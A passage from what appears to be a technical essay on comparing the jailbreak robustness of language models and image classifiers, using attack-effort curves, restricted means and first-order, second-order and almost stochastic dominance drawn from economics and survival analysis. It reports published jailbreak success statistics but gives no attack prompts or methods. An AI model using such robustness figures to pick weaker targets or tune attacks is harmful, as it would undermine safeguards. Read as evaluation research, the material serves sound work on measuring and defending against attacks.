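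Ranking by area removes the need to choose a reference alteration size, and the rankings barely changed when Scionis and colleagues tripled the attackers' query budget. But they acknowledge that an area cannot show whether a defence is stronger against small alterations or large ones. Two of their classifiers score almost the same, 60.4% and 59.5%, yet at the alteration size benchmarks normally use, the first classifies 58.9% of pictures correctly and the second 70.3%.

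### The verdicts on models A and B

| Summary | Model A | Model B | Safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR@1 | 5.0% | 10.0% | A |
| ASR@100 | 84.0% | 41.0% | B |
| Attempts to break 10% | 3 | 1 | A |
| Attempts to break 50% | 19 | 527 | B |
| Restricted mean effort, horizon 5 | 4.5 | 4.4 | A |
| Restricted mean effort, horizon 100 | 35.3 | 65.6 | B |
| RMJD, horizon 5 | 0.66 | 0.82 | A |
| RMJD, horizon 100 | 65.6 | 34.8 | B |
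| Average efficiency, 100 attempts | 0.54 | 0.34 | B |
| Exponent α | 1 | 0.1 | B |

(Average efficiency here follows the printed formula, with attempts in place of computation.)

B wins more rows, but the models shouldn't be ranked by counting rows, since anyone can add budgets, thresholds or horizons that favor either one. Average efficiency also depends on a horizon, and the model it favors changes at about ten attempts. Only the exponent needs no such setting, but it describes only the far end of the curve.

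### Why the plain average fails

A natural way to get rid of the horizon is to let the attack run until every request breaks and then take the ordinary average. Under the Beta model this average is infinite for both A and B. A request with chance θ per attempt takes 1/θ attempts on average, so the mean effort over all requests is

E[1/θ] = (1 / B(α, β)) · ∫ θ^(α−2) · (1 − θ)^(β−1) dθ

with the integral running from 0 to 1. Near zero the integrand behaves like θ^(α−2), and its integral is finite only if α is greater than 1. For such models the mean is (α + β − 1)/(α − 1). At α = 1 or below, requests with tiny θ are common enough to push the average past any limit, even though every single request breaks eventually.

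The restricted mean effort shows the divergence as the horizon grows:

| Horizon | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8.21 | 35.3 | 76.2 | 120 |
| Model B | 8.22 | 65.6 | 521 | 4,139 |

Each tenfold increase in the horizon eventually adds about 44 attempts to A's average, and it multiplies B's average by about eight. Neither average converges as the horizon grows, so a published average effort means little unless the horizon is reported with it.

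In practice, the implied mean number of attempts is usually infinite, because α is usually below 1, as it is in ten of the twelve fits by Feng and colleagues. The other two fits, both for ADV-LLM against Llama-3.1-8B, show how unstable a finite mean can be. With the HarmBench judge, α is 1.44 and the implied mean is about 2.5 attempts. With the GPT judge, α is 1.01 and the mean is about 78, although ASR@1 fell only from 68% to 57%. Because α is rounded to two decimals, the second mean could be anywhere between about 50 and 150.

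A finite test always gives a finite average, but a few hard requests can still dominate it. Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, ran one attack on 40 open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests and no limit on the number of rounds. The attack broke every request on every model, so the final ASR ties all 40 at 100%. The effort differs widely. Five of the models show the range:

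| Model | Mean rounds | Median rounds | Most rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 64.96 | 31 | 402 |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 16.90 | 2 | 926 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.03 | 5.5 | 40 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.46 | 1 | 316 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.59 | 1 | 6 |

The mean is above the median for all 40 models. Some skew would appear even if every round had the same chance of success on every request, but the mean would then be at most about twice the median. The observed mean is more than twice the median for 22 of the models.

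The clearest case is MiMo-7B-RL, where a single request took 926 of the attack's 1,690 rounds. By the mean, this model looks about twice as robust as Qwen2.5-7B, but without that request its mean would be 7.7 rounds, slightly below Qwen's. The median is hardly affected by such a request, but it would also stay the same if the request had taken a million rounds. A buyer worried about casual misuse may prefer the median, while a buyer whose most harmful requests are also the hardest to break has a reason to care about the tail.

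### The same problem in medicine

In medical statistics, survival curves can cross when, for example, an operation carries an early risk but leaves those who survive it better off than a drug would. The two traditional tools for comparing survival work poorly when the curves cross.

At each step of the follow-up period, the *log-rank test* compares the number of deaths in one group with the number expected if both groups faced the same risk. It then adds up the differences, so early and late differences can cancel if the curves cross. For 100 requests each on models A and B, the total number of broken requests on A is about 2.6 below expectation after two attempts and 0.5 above it after six. A test that stopped after six attempts would probably show no difference between two very different models.

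The *hazard ratio* compares the groups' risks of death at each moment among those still alive. The Cox model, the standard model for estimating it, assumes that this ratio stays constant. For an unbroken request, the hazard is the chance that the next attempt breaks it. Based on the attempt-by-attempt figures in the previous section, B's hazard is twice A's at the first attempt but only about an eighth of A's at the hundredth. A single fitted ratio would be some average of these changing ratios and would depend on how long the test ran.

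*Restricted mean survival time* is the average time lived up to a chosen horizon, or the area under the survival curve to that point. It is the medical original of restricted mean effort, and Talokar and colleagues modelled RMJD on its complement, the average time lost. It assumes nothing about the hazards, and its unit is easy to understand: over 100 attempts, a request on B holds out for 30 attempts longer on average than one on A. That repairs the main defect of the hazard ratio. Early and late differences can still cancel, as the near tie at a horizon of ten shows, and the choice of horizon still decides which of two crossing curves comes out ahead. (Requiring the restricted means to agree at every horizon would avoid that choice, at the price of leaving some pairs unranked.)

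### Two numbers can reveal a crossing

A single summary number ranks any two models as better, worse or tied, so it cannot show that their attack-effort curves cross. A tie does not indicate a crossing, because identical curves also tie and crossing curves usually do not. Every formula that produces a single number has this limitation.

When two summary numbers rank a pair of models differently, the disagreement can reveal that their curves cross. Call a number *consistent* if it never ranks a model below another whose success rate is at least as high at every budget. Final ASR, attempts to a threshold, restricted mean effort and RMJD are all consistent, but average efficiency is not. Suppose one consistent number puts the first model ahead and another puts the second ahead. If the first model's curve never rose above the second's, no consistent number could put the second ahead. The same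 holds with the models exchanged, so each curve is above the other somewhere and the two cross. The argument that used final ASR and average calls to show a crossing between the two sizes of Llama-3.1 is a special case.

In the forty-model data, the mean and the median rank 60 of the 780 pairs in opposite orders, so the curves in each of those pairs must cross. All the models faced the same attack and the same requests, so only the model differs between the two curves in a pair. MiMo-7B-RL is in 14 of the 60 pairs. In some of the others, the medians differ by one round or less, and another sample of requests could easily reverse their order.

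Curves can cross even when several summary numbers agree on which model is safer. Ehghaghi and colleagues used the attack PAIR to compare the open model Qwen3-4B with a version given extra safety training. The extra training raised C@0.5 from 31.3 to 44.8 trillion operations, lowered average efficiency from 16.6 to 7.6 in the units of their tables, and cut the final ASR from 98% to 75%. The retrained version is safer by all three measures, but the curves cross, and the original model was more robust against attackers with little computation.

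## Ranking only by first- and second-order dominance

An analyst who does not want to choose a summary number can require that every evaluator in a stated class agree before calling one model more robust than another. An evaluator is anyone with a belief about how attackers' effort budgets are distributed. One may expect casual users who give up after a single refusal, and another may expect scripts that run all night. If evaluators in the class disagree about two models, the analyst leaves the pair unranked.

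Economists developed this approach to compare incomes and investments. A Lorenz curve, for example, shows what share of a country's income goes to its poorest 10%, 20% and so on. In an influential 1970 article, the British economist Anthony Atkinson showed that every index of inequality contains a value judgement about which part of the distribution matters most (Brandolini, Jenkins and Micklewright, 2018, *Anthony Barnes Atkinson*). He also showed that if one Lorenz curve lies above another throughout, all the standard indices rank the two distributions the same way. If the curves cross, the ranking can depend on the index, just as the choice between models A and B depended on the budget or the horizon.

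### First-order dominance

Take budgets of 1 to H attempts, where the horizon H is now the largest budget that any attacker in the class has. Let w(b) be the share of attackers whose budget is b, so that the shares add up to 1. If attackers with large and small budgets make the same kinds of request, a randomly chosen attacker succeeds on a randomly chosen request with probability

V(w) = w(1)·F(1) + w(2)·F(2) + … + w(H)·F(H)

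Expected success is therefore the average of F over attacker budgets. Model X *dominates* model Y *to first order* if

F_X(b) ≤ F_Y(b) for every b from 1 to H

with a strict inequality for at least one b. In terms of effort to first success, P(T_X > b) is at least as high as P(T_Y > b) at every budget.

Model X first-order dominates model Y if the attack success rate is no higher for X than for Y at every budget, and lower at some budget. This is equivalent to expected success being no higher for X under every distribution of attacker budgets, and lower under some. If X's rate is no higher at any budget, its weighted average cannot be higher either, because the weights w(b) are never negative. Conversely, if X's rate is higher at some budget b, an evaluator who believes that every attacker has exactly that budget would prefer Y.

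First-order dominance requires no knowledge of the attackers except the horizon, but it leaves two models unranked if their curves cross even once below the horizon.

### Second-order dominance

A narrower class of evaluators agrees more often. Write G(k) for the success rates added up from the first attempt to the k-th:

G(k) = F(1) + F(2) + … + F(k)

This is the same sum as the RMJD of Talokar and colleagues. Model X dominates Y *to second order* if

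G_X(k) ≤ G_Y(k) for every k from 1 to H

again with a strict inequality somewhere. First-order dominance implies second-order dominance, since sums of lower numbers are lower. The reverse does not hold, because an early lead can outweigh a later deficit in the sum.

The matching class consists of evaluators who think that no budget is more common than a smaller one, so that w(1) ≥ w(2) ≥ … ≥ w(H). To see why, set w(H + 1) = 0 and replace each F(b) by G(b) − G(b − 1), with G(0) = 0. Collecting terms gives

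V(w) = Σₖ [ w(k) − w(k + 1) ] · G(k)

with the sum running from 1 to H. If the weights never rise, no bracket is negative, and lower sums G mean that expected success is no higher. Conversely, the class contains the evaluator who spreads attackers evenly over budgets 1 to k and for whom expected success is G(k)/k. If that evaluator is to agree for every k, X must have the lower or equal sum at every k.

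The same formula shows that any distribution whose weights never rise is a mixture of uniform ones. The uniform distribution over 1 to k has share k · [w(k) − w(k + 1)] in the mixture. Suppose 40% of attackers have one attempt, 30% have two, 20% have three and 10% have four. This population splits into four groups, with 10% of attackers having one attempt each, 20% spread evenly over one and two, 30% over one to three, and 40% over one to four. An analyst who checks the H uniform distributions has therefore checked all the others in the class.

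Restricted mean effort at horizon k + 1 equals k + 1 − G(k), so model X dominates Y to second order up to budget H exactly when X's restricted mean effort is at least as high as Y's at every horizon up to H + 1 and higher at at least one.

### Where the second order comes from

Hadar and Russell (1969, *Rules for ordering uncertain prospects*), Hanoch and Levy (1969), and Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970, *Increasing Risk*) established the second-order condition in economics. Grant (2004) credits the three pairs with deriving it independently. The survey *Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility* traces forms of stochastic dominance back to 1932 but dates their wide use only from 1969 and 1970.

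Rothschild and Stiglitz wanted to know when one random quantity is riskier than another with the same average. They considered three answers. The riskier quantity might be the safer one plus noise. It might be the one that every risk-averse person rejects. Or it might result from moving probability out of the centre of the distribution into both tails without changing the average. They proved that all three answers pick out the same pairs, and that in each such pair the cumulated difference between the two distribution functions never changes sign. (Leshno, Levy and Spector (1997) later found an error in one step of the proof and repaired it without changing the conclusions.)

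A fourth answer, higher variance, is not equivalent to the others. Variance ranks every pair of quantities with the same average, but Rothschild and Stiglitz showed that some risk-averse people prefer the higher-variance quantity in some pairs. Requiring all risk-averse people to agree gives only a partial order, because whenever the cumulated difference changes sign, there are two risk-averse people who rank the pair in opposite ways.

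Their risk-averse person has a utility function u that rises by smaller and smaller steps, so it is concave. For attack effort, u(t) can stand for the value to the defender of holding out until attempt t. Counting a request that survives all H attempts as broken at H + 1, the average value is

E[u] = u(H + 1) − Σ_b [ u(b + 1) − u(b) ] · F(b)

The steps of u act as the weights w(b). Delaying the first success from attempt b to attempt b + 1 stops only the attackers who give up after exactly b attempts, so the value of the delay is proportional to how common those attackers are. Any increasing u corresponds to some attacker-budget distribution, and a concave u to one whose weights never rise. Believing that larger budgets are no more common than smaller ones is therefore enough to justify using second-order dominance, even without risk aversion in the ordinary sense.

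Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024) applied both orders to language models in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*. They combined eight automatic quality measures into one score per answer and compared the distributions of scores over 5,000 samples. First-order dominance gave no clear ranking of the models, but second-order dominance, which adds up scores from the worst answers upwards, separated them more clearly. These distributions describe answer quality rather than attacker effort, but the gain in ranking power comes from the same summation in both cases.

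### The parallel with poverty lines

Poverty statistics are an even closer analogy than gambles. The usual poverty measure fixes a line and counts the share of people below it, as ASR@N fixes a budget and counts the share of requests broken within it. Anyone can dispute either threshold. In *On the Measurement of Poverty*, Atkinson (1987) recalls a 1920 inquiry into dockers' pay, where the statistician Arthur Bowley testified about a minimum basket of food. The union leader Ernest Bevin bought the food, brought in a few scraps of bacon, fish and bread on a plate, and asked whether this was enough breakfast for a man who carried heavy sacks of grain all day.

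Atkinson proposed varying the poverty line over a range and reporting a change in poverty only if the count moved in the same direction at every line. In his plot for the United States, the 1982 curve does not cross the 1974 or 1979 curve, so poverty had risen by 1982 at every line in the plotted range. The 1974 and 1979 curves cross at the official poverty line, where the two counts were identical, so his rule does not rank those two years.

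Atkinson compared those two years using the poverty deficit, the total amount by which the incomes of the poor fall short of the line. The deficit equals the area under the curve up to the line, and G(k) is the corresponding area for attacks. The deficit rose between 1974 and 1979, at the official line and over some range on either side of it, because deep poverty had become more common.

The drawback of this extra power, as Atkinson points out, is that the second-order condition can disagree with a simple count of the poor. A transfer from a very poor person to someone just below the poverty line can lift the second person over it, so the count falls although the poorest are worse off. Economists who regard a minimum income as a right may accept that result, and they have no reason to accept the second-order condition. A regulator whose rule limits ASR@N at one fixed N above 1 is in the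 same position, because the rule gives that budget more weight than smaller ones.

### The verdicts on models A and B

For the two invented models with Beta-distributed chances, the success rates and their sums, both in percentage points, are:

| Attempts | F, model A | F, model B | Sum, model A | Sum, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 24.5 |
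| 3 | 13.6 | 17.4 | 28.2 | 41.9 |
| 4 | 17.4 | 19.4 | 45.6 | 61.3 |
| 5 | 20.8 | 21.0 | 66.4 | 82.3 |
| 6 | 24.0 | 22.3 | 90.4 | 104.6 |
| 7 | 26.9 | 23.5 | 117.3 | 128.1 |
| 8 | 29.6 | 24.4 | 146.9 | 152.5 |
| 9 | 32.1 | 25.3 | 179.1 | 177.8 |
| 10 | 34.5 | 26.0 | 213.6 | 203.7 |

Up to a horizon of 5, model A has the lower success rate at every budget and dominates B to first order. The curves cross between the fifth and sixth attempts, which ends first-order dominance. But the sum of A's success rates stays below B's through the eighth attempt, so A still dominates to second order for horizons of 6, 7 and 8. The sums cross at the ninth attempt, so neither model dominates the other in either sense for horizons of 9 or more.

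At a horizon of 9, two evaluators in the second-order class disagree. One expects only single attempts and prefers A, at 5.0% against 10.0% for B. The other spreads attackers evenly over one to nine attempts and narrowly prefers B, with an average of 19.8% against 19.9% for A. Lengthening the horizon further cannot restore A's dominance, because the evaluator who prefers B remains in the class.

At a horizon of 8, A ranks above B, although an attacker with exactly eight attempts succeeds more often against A (29.6%) than against B (24.4%). This also illustrates the warning about fixed lines.

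The curves that Feng and colleagues fitted for text augmentation follow the same sequence. With the HarmBench judge, Llama-3.1-8B has first-order dominance over GPT-4.1-mini up to about 50 attempts and second-order dominance up to roughly 150. Neither model dominates from there to the end of the test at a thousand attempts. The fitted curves never cross under their other two attacks, so first-order dominance ranks the two models at every horizon.

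### Small budgets come first

Second-order dominance favors models that resist early attempts. Its sums all start at the first attempt, so F(1) is part of every sum, while F(H) is part of only the last. A model with the higher attack success rate on the first attempt can therefore never dominate, however the curves compare afterwards.

The two models that tied at an average of 50.5 calls show this bias. For attackers with up to 99 calls, the second order ranks the model whose requests all break at call 50 or 51 above the model on which half the requests break immediately and the rest never do. In Rothschild and Stiglitz's terms, effort on the lower-ranked model is effort on the other plus noise, and the second order always ranks a model lower for such noise.

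It is often reasonable to assume that small budgets are at least as common as large ones, because most people who try to misuse a chatbot probably do not persist for long. But the assumption has to hold for every increase in budget. A service that gives free users twenty messages a day could produce many attackers with a budget of exactly twenty, which makes w(20) larger than w(19) and puts the true distribution outside the class. An evaluator may also weight attackers by the harm they could do instead of by their number, which could give patient, well-funded attackers more weight than casual ones.

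For evaluators who put more weight on large budgets, there is a mirror image of the second order. It compares sums taken from the top:

F_X(k) + F_X(k + 1) + … + F_X(H) ≤ F_Y(k) + F_Y(k + 1) + … + F_Y(H) for every k from 1 to H

with a strict inequality somewhere. This holds exactly when expected success is no higher for X under every distribution whose weights never fall with budget, and lower under some. The proof is the earlier one run backwards, since each such distribution is a mixture of uniform distributions over k to H. In the economists' terms, the defender's utility now rises by larger and larger steps.

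The mirror order ranks model B above model A at a horizon of 9 and at every longer horizon. At a horizon of 9, the ninth attempt alone gives 32.1 for A and 25.3 for B, attempts 5 to 9 sum to 133.5 and 116.5, and all nine sum to 179.1 and 177.8. The remaining sums also favour B. At horizons of 6 to 8, the mirror order ranks neither model above the other, because B has the lower rate at the largest budget but A has the lower total.

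Because the curves cross only once, exactly one order ranks A and B at each horizon above 5. A's lead in the sums grows until the crossing and shrinks after it. If A is still ahead at the horizon, it was ahead at every earlier point, so it dominates to second order. If B has overtaken A by then, every sum from the top favours B. The uniform distribution over 1 to H belongs to both classes, so comparing the models under it shows which case applies. When the totals tie exactly, as for the two models that average 50.5 calls, both orders rank the pair, but in opposite directions.

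First- and second-order dominance may both fail to rank curves that cross more than once. This happens at a horizon of 150 attempts for models C and D, the invented pair with four levels of difficulty. C has the lower success rate at one attempt (9.7% against D's 12.5%) and at 150 (65.6% against 68.9%), but D has the lower average over all 150 budgets (53.1% against C's 57.0%). Neither second-order dominance nor its mirror can therefore rank them.

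### Too few pairs ranked

Ranking by dominance may leave too many pairs unranked, depending on the data. The five agents tested by Talokar and colleagues kept the same order at every number of strategies, so first-order dominance ranks all ten pairs. Among the forty open-weight models that Xiu and colleagues attacked, first-order dominance fails to rank at least 60 of the 780 pairs, because mean and median effort order those 60 differently.

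The five image classifiers measured by Risse and colleagues fall in between. If each of the three thresholds in the earlier table counts as one budget, the orders rank the following pairs:

| Order | Pairs ranked, of 10 | Pairs left unranked |
|---|---|---|
| First order | 6 | adversarial training against the two margin methods and robust-loss; margin + adversarial against robust-loss |
| Second order | 7 | adversarial, margin + adversarial and robust-loss against one another |
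| Mirror order | 9 | adversarial against universal margin |

The mirror order ranks robust-loss training above all the others, so a developer worried about large alterations has a clear choice, but one worried mainly about small alterations still has three candidates.

Amartya Sen has argued that such an outcome does not mean that the reasoning has failed. In *Reason and Justice* (Sen 2016), an option is *optimal* if it is at least as good as every other, and *maximal* if no other is better. Sen imagines a man who can prevent either the destruction of ancient Nineveh, with nobody killed, or the murder of a thousand people elsewhere. After thinking it through, the man may find neither outcome at least as good as the other and still know that both are better than the destruction of all Iraq. Either choice would be maximal, and he can act on it without claiming that it is best.

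First-order dominance eliminates the classifiers produced by standard training and universal margin training, because others do at least as well at every threshold. A buyer can choose among the remaining three on other grounds, such as accuracy on unaltered pictures, without picking a model that every evaluator would reject. Eliminating models this way helps most when there are many candidates. At horizons of 9 and above, a buyer who has only A and B to choose from and cannot narrow down the attackers learns only that the choice depends on something other than dominance.

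Partial knowledge can still settle many comparisons. In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) gives the example of the emperor Nero, whose gain from the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the combined losses of the other Romans. We can judge this without an exact exchange rate between one person's welfare and another's. Atkinson made the same point about poverty, writing that "such partial answers are better than no answers". Similarly, we can tell without a forecast of attackers that the classifier with standard training is the least robust of the five.

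Some theorists change the definition so that every pair can be ranked. In *Comparing Risks by Acceptance and Rejection*, Hart keeps the idea of uniform preference but lets decision-makers reject a gamble and keep their current wealth, then compares how consistently they reject each gamble. This produces two complete orders, but they are equivalent to rankings by numerical indices of riskiness, so the analyst is again using a single number per gamble. The analyst would also have to work out what corresponds to current wealth when the gamble is an attack on a language model.

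Whether one model dominates another depends only on their two curves, so adding a new model to the comparison cannot change the result. Many complete rankings lack this advantage. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues, 2023) cites work showing that when classifiers are ranked by their average rank over several data sets, adding another classifier can reverse the order of two already in the comparison. Jansen and colleagues deliberately allow some pairs to remain incomparable to avoid such effects.

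### One early budget can block a ranking

A more damaging objection is that a tiny difference can prevent a ranking. Suppose an attack breaks 2 requests in 1,000 on model X at the first attempt and none after that. On model Y it breaks 1 in 1,000 at the first attempt and the other 999 at the second. Almost anyone would call X safer, but neither first- nor second-order dominance ranks it above Y, because an attacker with only one attempt does slightly better against X. The pair stays unranked even though the second-order sums favour X by a wide margin at every larger horizon.

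*Comparing Two Samples Through Stochastic Dominance* (Arza, Ceberio and colleagues, 2022) describes a milder case from comparing algorithms. One quantity is nearly always close to 0.211. The other is near 0.219 with probability 92.5% and near 0.049 otherwise. If the values represent attack effort, the second model holds out longer on most requests but fails very early on a few. These early failures prevent the second model from having first-order dominance. They also give it the lower average effort, so second-order dominance ranks the first model higher. If only 1% of requests failed early, the second model would have the higher average but would still not dominate.

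The safety-trained version of Qwen3-4B that Ehghaghi and colleagues tested may be a real example, since the original model was more robust against attackers with little computation. If the original's lead starts at the smallest budget, the safety-trained version can't dominate it to first or second order, however much more robust it is at larger budgets.

The defence is that the analyst chose to include the evaluator who blocks the ranking. An analyst who thinks single-attempt attackers are irrelevant can say so and start the class at two attempts, after which X dominates Y to first order. For model B to dominate A, the class would have to leave out every attacker with fewer than six attempts. That is a strong assumption, and stating it is more informative than hiding it in an average. The analyst also has to set the starting point before the test, since an analyst who sets it afterwards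 can often choose the winner.

For second-order dominance, the sums must start where the class starts, so a class that starts at six attempts needs sums that start at six. Over budgets 6 to 8, model B has the lower success rate at each budget, yet sums that start at attempt 1 favour model A at all three. Atkinson notes the same problem with poverty lines, where a lower count throughout a narrow range of lines does not imply a lower deficit, because the deficit adds up everything below the line. The full class starts at one attempt, so a tester who recorded success rates only at 10 and 100 attempts cannot establish second-order dominance without assumptions about the missing part of the curve.

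Moving the starting point does not help when a small violation is in the middle of the range, or when the analyst cares about single attempts but not about a difference of one request in a thousand. Relaxed versions of dominance handle these cases by tolerating a violation that is small compared with the whole gap. A difference of one request may also be due to chance, in which case a statistical test would treat the pair as undetermined.

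### Why not go to higher orders

Summing once ranked some pairs that were previously unranked, so a natural next step is to sum again. Third-order dominance compares the sums of the sums, G(1) + G(2) + … + G(k), at every k up to the horizon. *More on the measurement of inequality* (Atkinson 2008, written in 1973) explores this approach for inequality, asking what can be said about two income distributions when their Lorenz curves cross.

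The third order ranks model A above model B at horizons up to 12, four attempts further than the second order. Versions common in finance also require the dominant option to have at least as high an average, and with that condition the third order adds nothing for this pair. The matching class of weights is again smaller. The weights must fall as budget rises, and each drop, including the final drop to zero beyond the horizon, must be no larger than the one before. For example, the difference in frequency between attackers with one attempt and those with two must be at least as large as the difference between those with two and those with three.

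In the economics of risk, a condition of this kind describes how a person's caution changes with wealth, and economists can compare it with how people save and invest. There is no obvious reason for attackers' budgets to obey it. Daily message limits, round numbers in a script and the price of computing time would all produce bumps in the distribution. Such bumps are already hard to reconcile with the second-order assumption, and the third-order assumption also requires smoothness.

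Higher orders favor small budgets even more strongly. Each round of summing gives the first success rate more weight relative to the later ones, and over a fixed horizon its weight eventually exceeds that of all the others combined. At a high enough order, the model with the lower ASR@1 therefore always ranks first. For a horizon of 100 attempts, this would place A above B, although after 100 attempts the attack has broken 84% of requests on A and 41% on B.

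## Ranking when dominance almost holds

Model B has a lower attack success rate than model A at 95 of the budgets from 1 to 100 attempts, and it leads by 43 percentage points at 100 attempts. Model A leads only at the first five budgets, by at most five points, but this is enough to leave the pair unranked under first-order dominance. Near-dominance rules ignore sufficiently small violations. They differ in how they define "small", and the most lenient ones amount to ranking models by a single summary number.

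### Excluding extreme preferences

Leshno and Levy (2002), in *Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers*, started from a choice between a certain dollar and a gamble that pays a million dollars with probability 99% and nothing otherwise. They expected everyone to take the gamble, yet neither prospect dominates the other to first or second order. The usual definition of risk aversion includes a person who values the first dollar but no money beyond it, and that person would take the certain dollar.

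They fix this by shrinking the class of utility functions. For a chosen ε below one half, a function stays in the class only if its steepest slope is at most 1/ε − 1 times its shallowest. With ε = 0.1, the limit is nine times. The person who wants only one dollar has a utility function with zero slope above one dollar, so it is outside the class for every ε.

As in the previous section, each step in the defender's utility corresponds to the share of attackers with a given budget. The condition on these steps therefore limits how unevenly attackers are spread across budgets. No budget up to the horizon may be more than 1/ε − 1 times as common as any other.

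### The violation ratio

Leshno and Levy proved that this smaller class agrees on a ranking exactly when the violation is at most a share ε of the whole gap between the curves. For budgets counted in attempts, the *violation ratio* of model X over model Y is

Σ max( F_X(b) − F_Y(b), 0 ) / Σ | F_X(b) − F_Y(b) |

with both sums running from 1 to the horizon H. It is 0 if X dominates Y to first order and 1 if Y dominates X. In the dollar example, with areas in place of sums, the ratio for the gamble is about one in a hundred million.

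To prove this, suppose no budget is more than r times as common as any other. The worst case for X gives each budget where X does worse r times the weight of each other budget. X still has lower or equal expected success if r times the violation is no larger than the remaining gap, which is equivalent to a violation ratio of at most 1/(1 + r).

For model A over model B, the ratio rises quickly once the curves have crossed:

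| Horizon | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation ratio of A over B | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Largest r at which all evaluators prefer A | 9.6 | 3.1 | 1.5 | none |

At a horizon of 100, the ratio of B over A is only 0.005, so B ranks above A for every evaluator who thinks no budget is more than 194 times as common as another.

Near-dominance excludes evaluators who hold some ordinary beliefs about attackers. Suppose an evaluator believes that half of all attackers stop after one attempt, half of the rest after the second, and so on. Expected success is then about 9% against A and 13% against B, so A is safer. But this belief makes the most common budget vastly more common than the rarest, so near-dominance excludes the evaluator as extreme. Leshno and Levy could defend their exclusions by saying that nobody would really take the dollar. An analyst of attacks can't defend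 this exclusion in the same way, because many people do give up after a refusal or two.

A better argument for relaxing dominance is that tiny changes can destroy it. In *Almost stochastic dominance via optimal transport*, Müller and Wiesel (2026) cite a proof that whenever one bounded quantity dominates another, an arbitrarily small change to one distribution can end the dominance. They also prove that a small change can raise the violation ratio only slightly, provided the two averages differ.

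### What the cut-off does

The analyst has to choose ε. Leshno and Levy call the choice subjective and suggest offering people pairs of gambles, improving one gamble until 95% of them choose it, and calculating the ratio at that point. An experiment like this wouldn't show how attackers' budgets are distributed, though a provider might get some idea of r from its usage logs.

At ε = ½, near-dominance gives the same ranking as the restricted mean. The limit r is then 1, which leaves only the evaluator who spreads attackers evenly over all budgets. The ratio of X over Y is below one half exactly when the gaps in X's favour add up to more than those against it. This happens when the sum of X's success rates is lower than Y's, which means X has the higher restricted mean effort at horizon H + 1. The verdict on A and B therefore changes between horizons of 8 and 9, where the sums of their success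 rates cross.

A stricter cut-off never reverses the verdict of the restricted mean. It withholds the verdict when too much of the gap points the other way:

| Cut-off | A ranks above B | Neither | B ranks above A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | horizons 1 to 5 | 6 to 25 | 26 and above |
| 0.10 | 1 to 6 | 7 to 18 | 19 and above |
| 0.20 | 1 to 6 | 7 to 13 | 14 and above |
| 0.50 | 1 to 8 | none | 9 and above |

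The horizon thus matters as much as it did for the restricted mean, and every cut-off in the table eventually favours B.

Published data show how much the relaxation can add. First-order dominance ranked six of the ten pairs among the five image classifiers measured by Risse and colleagues. If each of the three thresholds again counts as one budget, the other four pairs have these violation ratios:

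| Pair, with the classifier that comes out ahead first | Violation ratio |
|---|---|
| Adversarial over universal margin | 0.04 |
| Robust-loss over margin + adversarial | 0.06 |
| Robust-loss over adversarial | 0.14 |
| Margin + adversarial over adversarial | 0.24 |

A cut-off of 0.1 ranks two more pairs, and a cut-off of 0.25 ranks all ten, with robust-loss training first. The two smallest ratios come from violations of a single percentage point, which few buyers would care about. The largest comes from a four-point lead at the smallest alteration, and a buyer who expects mostly small alterations would have good reason to object to ignoring that lead.

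The same calculation works for the language models that Feng and colleagues tested. On the curves fitted for text augmentation with the HarmBench judge, GPT-4.1-mini's violation ratio over Llama-3.1-8B is about 0.06 at a horizon of 1,000 attempts, so GPT-4.1-mini ranks as safer under a cut-off of 0.1. But a single attempt succeeds almost three times as often against GPT-4.1-mini as against Llama. At a horizon of 100 attempts, the restricted mean still favours Llama, with a ratio of about 0.26.

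Relaxing the second order takes more care. Leshno and Levy proposed a condition for it, but Tzeng, Huang and Shih (2013) found a counterexample in *Revisiting Almost Second-Degree Stochastic Dominance*. One prospect pays 2 with probability three quarters and 5 otherwise, while the other pays 1 with probability one quarter and 3 otherwise. The first passes the proposed test with a ratio of 0.2, but a person in the permitted class can still prefer the second. The corrected rule from Tzeng and colleagues takes the ratio of the gaps between the summed curves and also requires the favoured option to have an average at least as high as the other's.

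When the curves cross once, the corrected rule never helps the model with the early lead. That model either already has exact second-order dominance or fails the requirement about averages. Model A gains nothing from the rule even at a horizon of 9, where it is behind on only the last of the nine sums.

### Measuring the gap in effort

Most applications to machine learning use a different ratio, which comes from del Barrio, Cuesta-Albertos and Matrán (2017), in *An optimal transportation approach for assessing almost stochastic order*. It compares the curves sideways. Let Q(t) be the budget at which a share t of the requests has broken, with unbroken requests counted at H + 1. The ratio of X over Y is then

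∫ max( Q_Y(t) − Q_X(t), 0 )² dt / ∫ ( Q_X(t) − Q_Y(t) )² dt

with t running from 0 to 1. Without the squares this would be Leshno and Levy's ratio again, since the area between two curves is the same whether one measures it sideways or upwards. Del Barrio and colleagues wanted a ratio with a known sampling distribution, so that they could build a significance test on it.

For A over B, the squared ratio is 0.08, 0.25, 0.47 and 0.66 at horizons 6 to 9. A cut-off of one half gives the same verdicts as before, but it won't always. Suppose an attack breaks 90 of 100 requests on model P at attempt 5 and the other 10 at attempt 100, while it breaks every request on model Q at attempt 15. Q has the higher average effort, 15 attempts against 14.5, and the ordinary ratio of P over Q is 0.51. The squared ratio is 0.11, which puts P well ahead, because after squaring, the 10 requests that last 85 attempts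 longer on P outweigh the 90 that break 10 attempts sooner.

Del Barrio and colleagues illustrate their index with normal distributions, where a higher mean always gives a ratio below one half. Attack effort is rarely so symmetrical and tends to have a long tail of hard requests. The two ratios are most likely to conflict when there is such a tail.

The squared ratio has a worse problem as a way of ranking. Müller and Wiesel point out that a fixed cut-off on it need not be transitive, whereas the unsquared version always is. Three invented models show how this can happen. The table lists the attempt at which each third of the requests breaks:

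| | Easiest third | Middle third | Hardest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 1 | 12 | 22 |
| Model Y | 2 | 12 | 20 |
| Model Z | 3 | 10 | 20 |

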